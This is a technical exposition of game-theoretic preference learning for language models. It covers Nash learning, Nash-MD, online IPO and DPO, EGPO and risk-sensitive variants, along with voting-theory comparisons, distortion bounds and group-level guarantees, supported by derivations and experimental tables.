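If one response beats every other, as the highest-scoring response does under Bradley–Terry, the equilibrium policy always produces it. The equilibrium can still differ from the reward-maximizing policy when the set of allowed policies is restricted. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose scores are 0, log 9 and log 2, and a policy that must give the first response twice the probability of the second. The policy with the highest average score uses only the first two responses, but a policy that always produces the third beats it 50.5% of the time.

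### The regularized equilibrium

Munos and colleagues add the usual KL penalty to the game, so the first player's payoff becomes

p(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

Each player pays a penalty for departing from the reference policy and receives the other's, so the payoffs still add up to 1. Against a fixed opponent, the last term is constant. The first player then faces the same problem as in the second stage of two-stage training, with the probability of beating the opponent in place of the reward. The best response is

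π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π')/τ),

where p(y ≻ π') is the probability that y beats a response from π'. The log-ratio gap is therefore

h(y, y') = [p(y ≻ π') − p(y' ≻ π')]/τ.

As in IPO, h cannot exceed 1/τ, because both probabilities lie between 0 and 1. At equilibrium, the policy is the best response to itself, so the same bound applies.

The penalty also makes the equilibrium unique. Suppose two policies π₁ and π₂ were each a best response to themselves. Taking the logarithm of both formulas, subtracting, and averaging the difference over each policy's responses gives

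τ [KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁)] = p(π₁ ≻ π₁) + p(π₂ ≻ π₂) − p(π₁ ≻ π₂) − p(π₂ ≻ π₁).

The first two terms on the right are one half each, and the last two probabilities add up to 1, so the right side is zero. Both KL divergences must then be zero, so the two policies are the same. Without the penalty there can be many equilibria. For example, if annotators are indifferent among all responses, every policy is an equilibrium.

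With only two responses, the difference between their win probabilities is p − ½ whatever the opponent does. The equilibrium is then exactly IPO's policy.

The equilibrium doesn't depend on the comparison distribution μ, so with three or more responses it differs from IPO's policy. In an earlier example, 80% of annotators prefer A to B and nearly everyone prefers B to a poor response C. At τ = 0.1, IPO raised the odds of A over B by a factor of 20 or 1.4, depending on how often C appeared in the data. With a uniform reference policy, the regularized equilibrium raises them by a factor of about 20 in both cases, because the trained policy rarely produces C.

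### A cycle with unequal majorities

Munos and colleagues describe a population with three types of annotator. The first always prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B. Each is indifferent about the other pairs. If the three types make up 20%, 40% and 40% of the population, annotators choose B over A 60% of the time, A over C 70% of the time, and C over B 70% of the time.

Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy produces A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%. Each response's share is proportional to how far the winner's win rate exceeds 50% in the comparison between the other two. Against this mixture, A wins 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 50% of the time. The same calculation gives 50% for B and C, so no opposing policy can win more than half the time.

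B has the lowest average win rate under uniform comparisons, 0.47, compared with 0.53 for A and 0.50 for C. B still appears often in the equilibrium because only B beats A. The table compares the regularized equilibrium with IPO's policy when μ and the reference policy are both uniform.

| τ | Equilibrium: A | B | C | IPO: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.7% | 30.6% | 26.7% | 44.8% | 23.0% | 32.1% |
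| 0.01 | 41.3% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 96.4% | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| No penalty | 40% | 40% | 20% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Under strong regularization, the two policies are similar. As τ falls, IPO's policy ends up producing A almost every time, even though 60% of annotators prefer B.

Munos and colleagues compare the equilibrium with reward maximization that has no KL penalty. If the three types are almost equally common, a tiny change in their shares can switch the reward-maximizing policy from always producing A to always producing B, while the equilibrium barely changes. A KL penalty would make that switch gradual, so the contrast matters mainly when regularization is weak.

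### Nash-MD step by step

A simple way to look for the equilibrium is self-play, in which the policy repeatedly shifts towards responses that beat its current ones. When preferences are cyclic, the policy may move from A to B to C and back to A. The average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium even if the latest policy keeps circling. But using that average would require storing every past version of the language model, so developers want the final policy itself to approach the equilibrium, which is called last-iterate convergence.

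Munos and colleagues prove this for an algorithm called Nash-MD, after mirror descent, a standard optimization method. With step size η, each round has three steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy: π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ). This geometric mixture shrinks every log-ratio gap by a factor of 1 − ητ.
2. Find the probability p(y ≻ π_mix) that each response beats a response from the mixture.
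3. Choose the policy that maximizes η p(π ≻ π_mix) − KL(π ‖ π_mix). The solution is π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) exp(η p(y ≻ π_mix)).

Together, these steps change the log-ratio gap between y and y' to

h_{t+1} = (1 − ητ) h_t + η [p(y ≻ π_mix) − p(y' ≻ π_mix)].

If training starts at the reference policy, the gap stays within 1/τ at every round, because (1 − ητ)/τ + η = 1/τ.

Let π* be the regularized equilibrium. Each round multiplies the bound on KL(π* ‖ π_t) by 1 − ητ and adds 2η². A constant step size therefore guarantees only that the policy gets close to the equilibrium. With steps that shrink as 2/(τ(t + 2)), the divergence after T rounds is at most

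8/(τ²(T + 1)).

Reducing this bound to 0.01 takes about 80,000 rounds at τ = 0.1. The theorem also assumes that each response has its own separate probability and that the win probabilities are exact.

The version for language models makes several approximations. Computing the geometric mixture exactly would require a sum over all possible texts, so the software mixes the two models' logits one token at a time. Instead of solving the third step, it draws y from the current policy and y' from the mixture, then moves the policy's parameters in the direction

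∇ log π(y) × [p(y ≻ y') − ½ − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

The developer also chooses a fixed weight for the reference policy in the mixture, separately from τ. A weight of 0 gives self-play, and a weight of 1 makes the policy always compete with the reference. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* shows that any weight above 0 changes where training converges. The mixture is then the equilibrium of a game with stronger regularization, τ/(1 − weight), and the trained policy is only the best response to that mixture.

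### The first summarization experiments

Munos and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarize texts, using a 3-billion-parameter preference model to compare summaries. They trained the preference model on 92,820 human comparisons, and its test accuracy peaked at about 78%, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. They then used PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model, to make 2,000 comparisons between summaries from each pair of policies.

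| Policy | Win rate over the reference policy | Win rate over two-stage training |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage training | 99.0% | – |
| Self-play (weight 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Reference as opponent (weight 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The results support competing with a mixture, but they are weak evidence that the game improves on two-stage training. Munos and colleagues tried several weights to find the best one, and at a weight of 0.25 the win rate over two-stage training was only 51.9%. They caution that the two approaches used different learned models and that they didn't tune the methods thoroughly. They also didn't include DPO as a baseline.

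"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" suggests that the policy trained only against the reference did poorly because it exploited flaws in the preference model. But that policy also had the lowest preference-model score against the reference, which is the score it was trained to maximize. Weak optimization is a more likely explanation. Once a policy beats a fixed opponent almost every time, further improvements barely change its win probability, so the training signal fades.

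### Why online IPO has the same equilibrium

In the terms of the game, offline IPO's optimum is the regularized best response to a fixed opponent, the comparison distribution μ.

In online IPO, the current policy generates both responses in each new pair, and a preference model estimates which one annotators would prefer. Training uses the usual squared loss but treats the sampling distribution as fixed when computing the gradient. It can converge only when the policy is the best response to the distribution that generated the data. Because the policy itself generates the data, it must be a best response to itself, which is the condition for the regularized equilibrium. The expected gradient also points in the same direction as in self-play, although IPO was not designed as a game.

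Online DPO's fixed point generally differs from the equilibrium. With two responses, online DPO sets τh to the log-odds of the preference, whereas the equilibrium sets it to p − ½. These values are equal only when annotators are evenly split. If Bradley–Terry holds, the optimum of ordinary two-stage training is also a fixed point of online DPO.

### Comparing online IPO with online DPO

Most comparisons between game-based methods and DPO also vary the data source, because DPO normally trains on a fixed dataset. The paper that introduced online IPO removed this difference by training every method on new summaries from a 770-million-parameter policy, labeled by the same 3-billion-parameter preference model. It tested online versions of IPO, DPO and SLiC, along with Nash-MD and IPO-MD, a mixture version of IPO. The policies trained on prompts from XSum, a dataset of news articles, and PaLM 2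 judged the results.

The researchers tried five values of τ for each method and selected the best checkpoint. They then repeated training with three random seeds and compared every pair of runs on 2,000 prompts.

| Method | Win rate over online DPO | Win rate over two-stage training |
|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 60.8% | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD | 60.0% | 77.8% |
| Online SLiC | 50.7% | 72.8% |
| Nash-MD | 48.0% | 72.9% |
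| Online DPO | – | 72.7% |

IPO still outperformed DPO when both used the same source of data and the same judge. Because the labels were probabilities, DPO's optimal reward gaps were finite, so infinite gaps cannot explain its lower win rate. The win rates varied by about four percentage points between runs.

Nash-MD had no advantage over DPO and lost to online IPO 62% of the time. Nash-MD and online IPO aim for nearly the same equilibrium, so that equilibrium cannot be the main reason for IPO's success. One difference is that an IPO update changes the probabilities of both responses in a pair, while a Nash-MD update changes only one directly. Using both responses can make the gradient less noisy. Online DPO also uses both, so this would explain IPO's lead over Nash-MD but not its lead over DPO. The experiment covered only one task and a small model.

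### Self-play and extragradient methods

Later algorithms differ mainly in the opponent they use and in whether they keep pulling the policy back towards the reference policy. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) summarizes the main algorithms' guarantees, and the table adds the opponent used in each update.

| Method | Opponent | Pull towards the reference | What converges |
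|---|---|---|---|
| SPO and SPPO | Current policy | No | Average of past policies |
| INPO | Current policy | Yes | Final policy, if it stays near the reference |
| Nash-MD | Mixture of current policy and reference | Yes | Final policy |
| EGPO | Look-ahead policy | Yes | Final policy |

SPO and SPPO, two forms of self-play, seek the equilibrium of the game without a KL penalty. In the basic form of their update, the gap grows by η times the difference in win probabilities and never shrinks. If everyone prefers the first of two responses, that difference is always one half, so the gap grows without limit. The bound on h therefore depends on both the KL penalty and the bounded payoff, and a game without the penalty can produce the same extreme policy as DPO.

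INPO (iterative Nash policy optimization) keeps the KL penalty. Its guarantee assumes that the policy stays close to the reference throughout training, which Zhou and colleagues note is hard to ensure. For the plain self-play update with a KL penalty, they list a guarantee only for the average policy. But Munos and colleagues cite a proof that the final policy also converges, at a speed that depends on the smallest probability in the reference policy, which is tiny for a language model.

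In each round, EGPO first computes the policy that a self-play update would produce, then returns to the starting policy and updates it against that look-ahead policy. This counteracts self-play's tendency to circle the equilibrium. With exact preferences, the KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ each round. Noise in the estimated preferences adds a fixed error but doesn't slow convergence.

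This guarantee is much weaker for language models because the step size η can't exceed 1/(τ + 2K + 1), where K is the number of possible responses. At τ = 0.1, the bound takes about 49 rounds to halve with three possible responses and about 14 million rounds with a million.

To implement EGPO, Zhou and colleagues use an IPO loss with three responses. Two responses, y and y', supply the gap, and each is compared with a third, y'', from the opponent:

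[h(y, y') − (I(y, y'') − I(y', y''))/τ]²,

where I is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In theory y and y' should be uniform draws from all possible responses, which would mostly be gibberish. The experiments instead sampled from the current policy with unusually high randomness.

Zhou and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and safety. EGPO's best checkpoint beat the reference policy 77.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for Nash-MD and 72.8% for online IPO. EGPO beat online IPO in 56–58% of direct comparisons. The same preference model supplied the training signal and judged the responses, and the paper treats its preferences as the true ones. The results therefore show that EGPO optimizes that model better, but they don't measure whether people would prefer its responses.

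Implementation had a larger effect than the choice of algorithm. A version of Nash-MD built on the IPO loss beat the original policy-gradient version about 70% of the time. The baselines did not include DPO.

### Risk-sensitive games

A policy can have a good average win rate and still consistently lose to some of its opponent's responses. Suppose one response wins with probability 0.6 against each of the opponent's responses, while another always beats 60% of them and always loses to the other 40%. Both have an average win rate of 0.6, so they have the same payoff in the ordinary game.

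*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. One such measure, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst share of outcomes. When that share is a quarter, the first response in the example scores 0.6 and the second scores 0. Since both players assess risk the same way, a symmetric equilibrium still exists. Horwitz and colleagues prove that self-play can find it quickly if the adjustment for risk is small enough relative to τ. The adjusted win probability stays between 0 and 1, so h still cannot exceed 1/τ.

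Part of the motivation is that averages hide disagreement between people, but the main version of the method doesn't address this. It applies the risk measure to the opponent's responses, after the preference model has already averaged over annotators. If 80% of annotators like a response and it would harm the other 20%, its preference probability can be 0.8 against every opponent, and the adjustment leaves it at 0.8. The framework also allows a risk measure over groups of annotators, which could detect the disagreement between groups if the data recorded who gave each label.

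In experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF, a policy won only if a language model preferred its response and a separate model rated it safer. On the worst eighth of a random sample of prompts, the best risk-sensitive policy won 37.1% of comparisons, compared with 27.1% for ordinary online IPO. Each figure is uncertain by around 10 points because the sample had only 100 prompts. On the worst quarter of prompts, averaged over four test sets, the five risk-sensitive settings beat ordinary online IPO by 0.2 to 5.0 points. Some of the gain may come from less noisy training, because measuring risk requires several opponent responses per comparison and the ordinary baseline appears to have used one.

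In the same experiments, Horwitz and colleagues retrained EGPO alongside online IPO and found no consistent advantage for EGPO. On the worst eighth of prompts, EGPO's win rate in the random sample was 27.9%, slightly above online IPO's, but on prompts with mild safety problems it was 41.2%, compared with 50.8% for online IPO.

### How errors in the preference model reach the policy

The convergence results all concern the equilibrium of the preferences the algorithm receives, which usually come from a learned model. Small errors in that model have a small effect on win rates. Without a KL penalty, if no preference probability is wrong by more than ε, the equilibrium of the learned preferences wins at least ½ − ε of the time against any opponent under the true preferences.

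The policy itself can change much more. In the unequal cycle, suppose 51% of annotators prefer B to A, instead of 60%, and the model estimates 49%. The true equilibrium is 49% A, 49% B and 2% C, but the learned one always produces A. This mistake lowers the win rate only slightly, because annotators are almost evenly split between A and B.

A KL penalty makes the policy less sensitive to error. At τ = 0.1 with a uniform reference policy, the same error raises A's probability only from 54% to 57%. For the ordinary game, Horwitz and colleagues' result implies that the KL divergence between the true and learned equilibria is at most ε²/τ². Repeating the uniqueness calculation with a different preference function for each policy shows that the error can move at most a fraction ε/(2τ) of the policy's probability. An error of 0.05 can move up to 2.5% of it at τ = 1 and up to 25% at τ = 0.1. At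 τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used, the bound exceeds 100% for errors above 0.016 and so gives no information.

These bounds also require the preference model to be accurate on every pair, including pairs of responses unlike any in the data. Training tends to push the policy toward responses that the model compares inaccurately. With the preference model from the first summarization experiments as the judge, and the KL penalty counted in the payoff, self-play beat two-stage training 74% of the time. With PaLM 2 as the judge, it won 49% of the time. The KL penalty may account for some of the difference, but much of the apparent improvement was probably specific to the preference model.

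More data of the same kind may not help. Huang and colleagues, who proposed χPO, construct two sets of preferences that no method can reliably tell apart using the available comparisons, even though the data cover an equilibrium policy well in both cases. No matter how many comparisons a method receives, in one of the two cases some rival beats its policy at least 53% of the time on average. The Bradley–Terry assumption lets a method learn something about a rival's score from a comparison with any other response. Without that assumption, a rival's results against one response give no information about how it would do against the trained policy.

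Munos and colleagues note that a developer could avoid a learned preference model by asking people to judge each new pair during training. This would take a lot of labeling. The online IPO experiments used up to 960,000 comparisons (30,000 steps of 32 pairs each), about ten times as many as in the human dataset used to train their preference model.

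## Average win rate, equilibrium and average utility compared

If preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, developers can't judge a method by whether it recovers the true scores, because there are none. They could instead aim for a policy that beats typical responses as often as possible, one that no other policy beats, or one that benefits users most on average. These goals can favor different responses even with unlimited data.

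### One set of preferences with two winners

Suppose annotators prefer A to B and A to C with probability 0.51 each, and B to C with probability 0.99. If all pairs are compared equally often, including each response with itself (which counts as 0.5), the average win rates are 0.51 for A, 0.66 for B and 0.33 for C. DPO and IPO both rank responses by average win rate, so both favor B. Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy always produces A, because a majority prefers A to each of the others.

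B comes first only because C is a common opponent. A's average win rate minus B's is

0.01 − 0.49 μ(C),

where μ(C) is C's share of the comparison distribution. Below a share of 1/49, or about 2%, A comes first. If C makes up 1% of the distribution, for example, A's average win rate is 0.505 and B's is 0.500. The Nash policy doesn't depend on μ, so it produces A either way.

It does depend on regularization. The table uses a uniform reference policy and, for IPO, uniform comparisons.

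| τ | Equilibrium: A | B | C | IPO: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 50% | 4% | 17% | 80% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 73% | 27% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At τ = 0.1, even the equilibrium slightly favors B, because the penalty keeps C at 4% of the policy's own responses and B gains more than A does from facing C. With this reference policy, the equilibrium favors A only when τ is below about 0.08.

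Either choice is defensible. The argument for A is that a majority would object to replacing it with any other response, and that adding a poor response to the data shouldn't change which good response wins. The argument for B is that A is divisive. If every annotator has a firm ranking, these preferences are possible only if at least 50% of annotators rank A first and at least 48% rank it last. For example, 50% might rank the responses A, B, C, 1% A, C, B, and 49% B, C, A. In that population, 99% rank B first or second.

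The rankings don't show how much annotators value each option. Suppose A is worth 1 to the 51% who rank it first and nothing to the rest. If B is worth 0.9 to the 50% who rank it second and 1 to the 49% who rank it first, its average value is 0.94, against 0.51 for A. If B is worth only 0.1 and 0.2 to those two groups, its average is 0.15 and A is the better option, even though annotators would make the same choices in both cases.

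### The Borda rule and maximal lotteries

Voting theorists have studied both selection rules under other names. Under the Borda rule, a voter who ranks three candidates gives two points to the first, one to the second and none to the last. A candidate's points from one ballot equal the number of rivals it beats on that ballot, so the totals follow from the pairwise preferences. In the population above, the average scores are 1.02 for A, 1.48 for B and 0.50 for C. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies reward-based training without a KL penalty with the Borda rule, and Nash learning with a rule called maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery is a random choice among candidates that no other random choice beats on average.

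A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every rival in a head-to-head majority vote, and A is the Condorcet winner here. Maximal lotteries always select a Condorcet winner if one exists, but the Borda rule may not.

The rules also differ in how they treat duplicates. Suppose a dataset contains 50 paraphrases of A, 50 of B and one copy of C, and annotators are indifferent between paraphrases. If they compare all 101 texts equally often, C is rarely the opponent, so the Borda choice moves from B to a version of A. Gölz and colleagues note that copying a response has the same effect as giving it more weight in μ. A maximal lottery can only split a response's original probability among its copies. With a KL penalty, this holds as long as the reference policy gives the copies the same total probability as the original.

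Maximal lotteries have faults too. Kim and colleagues list them as violating monotonicity, the requirement that a response should not lose probability when voters come to like it more. This can happen in the earlier cycle with unequal majorities, where annotators preferred B to A 60% of the time, A to C 70% and C to B 70%, and the equilibrium produced A 40% of the time. If support for A over C rises to 80% and nothing else changes, A's share falls to 33%, while B's rises from 40% to 50%. B gains because C, the only response that beats it, has become weaker.

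Near-ties can also make a method's choice change abruptly. In the example with A, B and C, if 2% of annotators switched from preferring A to preferring B, the unregularized Nash policy would switch from always producing A to always producing B. The Borda rule would still choose B, but its choice can change just as abruptly when two average win rates are nearly equal.

### Smith consistency

When there is no Condorcet winner, we can still require a policy to avoid responses that lose to all the leading ones. The leading responses form the Smith set, which is the smallest group such that a majority prefers each member to each response outside the group. A method is Smith consistent if it only produces responses from this set.

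Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study games in which the payoff is some function Ψ of the preference probability. They assume that no pair is exactly tied and that Ψ is continuous at one half. The game is then Smith consistent exactly when

Ψ(p) + Ψ(1 − p) = 2Ψ(½) for every p, and Ψ(p) < Ψ(½) for every p below one half.

Both the preference probability and its log-odds satisfy this condition. A is therefore still the equilibrium in our example when the payoff is log-odds, even though the log-odds of B beating C are 4.60 and the log-odds of each of A's wins are only 0.04. B has the highest average log-odds against uniformly chosen opponents. The choice between A and B thus depends on how the opponent is chosen, not on whether the payoff is bounded.

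The guarantee is limited in practice. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use don't satisfy p(y ≻ y') + p(y' ≻ y) = 1, so the trained policy may not be Smith consistent. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty. In our example, with the penalty at τ = 0.1, the equilibrium produces B or C 54% of the time, even though the Smith set contains only A.

### Average utility and distortion

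Gölz and colleagues judge methods by how much they benefit users. In their model, each user i gets a utility u_i(y) between 0 and 1 from each response and follows Bradley–Terry individually:

P(i prefers y to y') = σ(β[u_i(y) − u_i(y')]).

The choice sharpness β measures how reliably people choose the response that is better for them, and it is the same for everyone. Many papers use the same letter for the regularization strength, which is a different quantity. As in the earlier two-group cycle, the pooled preferences need not fit Bradley–Terry.

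A method's distortion is the largest ratio, over all such populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that the method always delivers at least half of the best achievable average utility.

This analysis assumes one prompt with a finite number of responses, allows any probability distribution as the policy, and takes the number of comparisons to infinity. In the basic model, the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from μ, which gives every response a positive probability. Utilities must also be comparable between people, and the ratio depends on which utility level is set to zero.

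### Why some loss is unavoidable

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can reach a distortion of 1 when each user makes only one comparison. Suppose there are many responses, one of which is special. A minority, with share q, gets utility 1 from the special response and 0 from the others. The majority gets a small utility ε from each ordinary response and 0 from the special one. We can choose q so that the two groups cancel out:

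q[σ(β) − ½] = (1 − q)[σ(βε) − ½].

Every preference probability is then one half, so the data contain no information about which response is special. With enough responses, for any method there is some choice of special response that the method will almost always miss.

Average utility is q for the special response and (1 − q)ε for each ordinary one. As ε shrinks, the ratio of the two approaches

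D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. Gölz and colleagues suggest β = 4.6, which means that a user picks the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. D is then 2.34. With ε = 0.1, for example, a minority of 19% is enough to balance the votes, and the special response has an average utility of 0.187, against 0.081 for the others.

The information is missing because the logistic function flattens as utility differences grow, so one person's strong preference moves the pooled probability less than several people's weak preferences with the same total utility.

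### The guarantee for Nash learning

Nash learning matches this lower bound exactly, so its distortion is (½ + o(1))β, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as β grows. The proof is short. Let z be the difference between a user's utilities for y and y'. The slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4, so if z is positive, σ(βz) − ½ is at most βz/4. If z is negative, σ(βz) − ½ is at most βℓz, where ℓ = [σ(β) − ½]/β is the slope of the straight line joining the endpoints. Since utilities are nonnegative and ℓ is at most 1/4, in both cases

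σ(βz) − ½ ≤ β[u(y)/4 − ℓu(y')].

We average both sides over users, responses y from the Nash policy, and responses y' from the policy with the highest average utility. No policy beats the Nash policy, so the averaged left side can't be negative. The Nash policy's average utility is therefore at least 4ℓ = 1/D times the highest.

The same argument works when both players must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. It also works for the usual KL penalty if we compare the trained policy only with policies no further from the reference than it is.

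A distortion of D can still mean a large loss. In the earlier cooking example, a short recipe was slightly better for 80% of users, and a version with allergy warnings was much better for the other 20%. If we rescale the largest benefit to 1, with β = 10, the short recipe has an average utility of 0.08 and the version with warnings has 0.20. About 58% of choices favor the short recipe, so the unregularized Nash policy always produces it and achieves 40% of the best average utility. At β = 10, the policy is guaranteed only 20% of the best average utility.

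### Reward-based training and DPO

Average win rate has a weaker guarantee because its fixed opponents may differ from the best policy. Gölz and colleagues have to apply the inequality twice, once to the chosen response and once to the best one, which gives an upper bound of D². They also prove a lower bound that exceeds D for every β. The last column uses β = 4.6.

| Method | Distortion | At β = 4.6 |
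|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least (½ + o(1))β | at least 2.3 |
| Nash learning | (½ + o(1))β | 2.3 |
| Reward-based training and DPO, no KL constraint | at least (1 − o(1))β, at most of order β² | 3.1 to 5.5 |
| Reward-based training and DPO, KL constraint | can grow exponentially in β | at least 5.2 |

IPO also maximizes average win rate, so without regularization it has the same distortion as DPO. Therefore, this guarantee doesn't improve when the objective uses the bounded preference probability instead of its log-odds.

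The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the comparison distribution and the reference policy. The following example, with β = 4.6, gives the 5.2 in the table. A 4% minority gets utility 1 from response b and 0 from a and c. The other 96% get 0.22 from a, 0 from b and 1 from c. Response c makes up 99% of the comparison distribution, but the reference policy splits nearly all its probability evenly between a and b.

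Both a and b usually lose to c, but b wins 4.9% of those comparisons and a wins 4.6%, so b has the higher average win rate, although 70% of annotators would choose a over b. The KL constraint keeps c rare but allows any split between a and b, so reward-based training moves almost all the probability to b. Average utility is 0.04 for b and 0.21 for a. If β doubles to 9.2, the ratio rises to about 300 in a similar population, while the guarantee for Nash learning weakens only from 2.3 to 4.6.

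If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, reward-based training can do arbitrarily badly at any β. Datasets that deliberately pair strong responses with weak ones violate independence, but they don't necessarily come near the worst case. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly reward-based training can do when μ equals the reference policy, which is a common way to collect data. Their only lower bound for that case is the one without a KL constraint.

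The results also assume that the Nash policy is based on accurate preferences for every pair. With limited data, the error term contains 1/μ_min², where μ_min is the probability of the rarest response in μ. That probability is tiny for a language model, so the finite-sample bound guarantees almost nothing unless the preference model generalizes well.

### Asking each user more than once

Repeated comparisons by the same person can reveal how strong a preference is. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many are enough to rank language models by average utility. If each user compares the same two responses d times and the first wins W times, one of their methods estimates the utility gap as

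(1/β)[H_W − H_(d−W)], where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H₀ = 0.

When this estimate is averaged over users, its error shrinks exponentially in d, so the number of repeats needed grows only like log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two models. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better. Constraining each user's estimated gap to the possible range before averaging instead takes about 1/Δ² repeats, because the constraint biases the estimates.

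Two repeats are not enough when the pooled vote is evenly split, because both responses then win twice in a row equally often. Three repeats can be enough, as in the example with a 19% minority, where the special response wins all three comparisons for 22.9% of users and the ordinary one for 18.7%.

Aiyer and Shao assume that β is known and that a person's repeated choices are independent. People who remember their previous answer would violate independence and make weak preferences look strong. Repeats are also uncommon in existing data. In January 2024, Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

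*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using the time people take to choose as extra information about average utility. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) aims to recover the ranking by average utility from choices alone. Single comparisons cannot identify this ranking for every population, so any guarantee of recovering it from such comparisons alone requires an assumption that restricts how users differ.

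### Guarantees for groups of users

A policy can have high average utility and still serve some groups badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) observe that the guarantee for Nash learning applies only to the population as a whole. They propose groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF) for services that know something about each user, such as account settings.

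The developer defines the groups in advance, and they may overlap. GLHF keeps a separate policy for each group and answers each user with a weighted mixture of the policies for that user's groups. After each comparison, it updates those policies and their weights. With enough data, every group's distortion is at most D, measured against the best single policy for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows logarithmically with the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users.

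Brodkey and colleagues also show that D can't be improved in general, because group membership may reveal nothing about preferences. But if nearly all members of a group share a favorite response, and the KL constraint allows the policy to always produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In our three-response example, a service that could identify the users who ranked A first could give them A and the others B.

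GLHF was tested on two datasets. In one, 3,369 people rated four coffees. In the other, a language model playing different personas rated six answers to a question about why the sky is blue. Each person or persona supplied one comparison for training. The table shows the average distortion of the worst-served group.

| Policy | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
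| Untrained uniform choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, Nash learning raised average utility but left the group it served worst worse off than a random choice would have. Every choice in these runs followed the ratings exactly, so β was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. With β = 4, the results for coffee were similar, at 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgment after examining a separate sample, and they didn't test DPO or other reward-based training. The experiments therefore show the value of knowing a user's group more than the merits of an equilibrium.

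### Matching the split in preferences

Some researchers think a model should produce both A and B if 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B. Preference matching makes the policy's odds equal the annotators' odds, which under Bradley–Terry requires π(y) to be proportional to exp(r(y)). Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff based only on pairwise preferences gives a game whose unique equilibrium is always the preference-matching policy. Their proof assumes that the payoff for each pair depends only on the ratio of the two target probabilities, and that the rule doesn't change with the number of responses.

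The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to games with a KL penalty, which can achieve preference matching. Under Bradley–Terry, if the payoff is the log-odds, each player's best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ), whatever the opponent does. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, this is preference matching, and DPO has the same optimum. However, a reference policy that is uniform over all texts would be useless in practice.

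Kim and colleagues define a similar goal without Bradley–Terry. If a share w of people rank a response first, the policy should produce it with probability at least αw, for some positive α that may depend on the population. The Borda rule and maximal lotteries don't meet this goal for any α, because either can give a response zero probability when 49% of people rank it first. A policy that picks a person at random and produces their favorite response meets it with α = 1.

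But pairwise data don't always reveal people's favorites. Every preference probability is one half if half of the population ranks the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, and also if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Yet B is nobody's favorite in the first population and the favorite of half the people in the second. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate which shares of people could rank each response first, given the data, and build a policy that is at least weakly proportional to those shares. An adjustable setting moves the policy towards the Condorcet winner when there is one. In our three-response example, the data narrow the shares to 50–51% for A, 48–49% for B and at most 1% for C.

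Proportional representation can satisfy fewer people than always producing the majority's choice. If 51% want A, 49% want B and the policy produces each in proportion, a user gets the response they prefer 0.51² + 0.49² = 50.02% of the time. Always producing A would satisfy 51%. Proportionality spreads the disappointment more evenly, which may matter if the same people would otherwise lose on every prompt. If the split comes from people wavering over a small difference in quality, producing the worse response about half the time has no such benefit.
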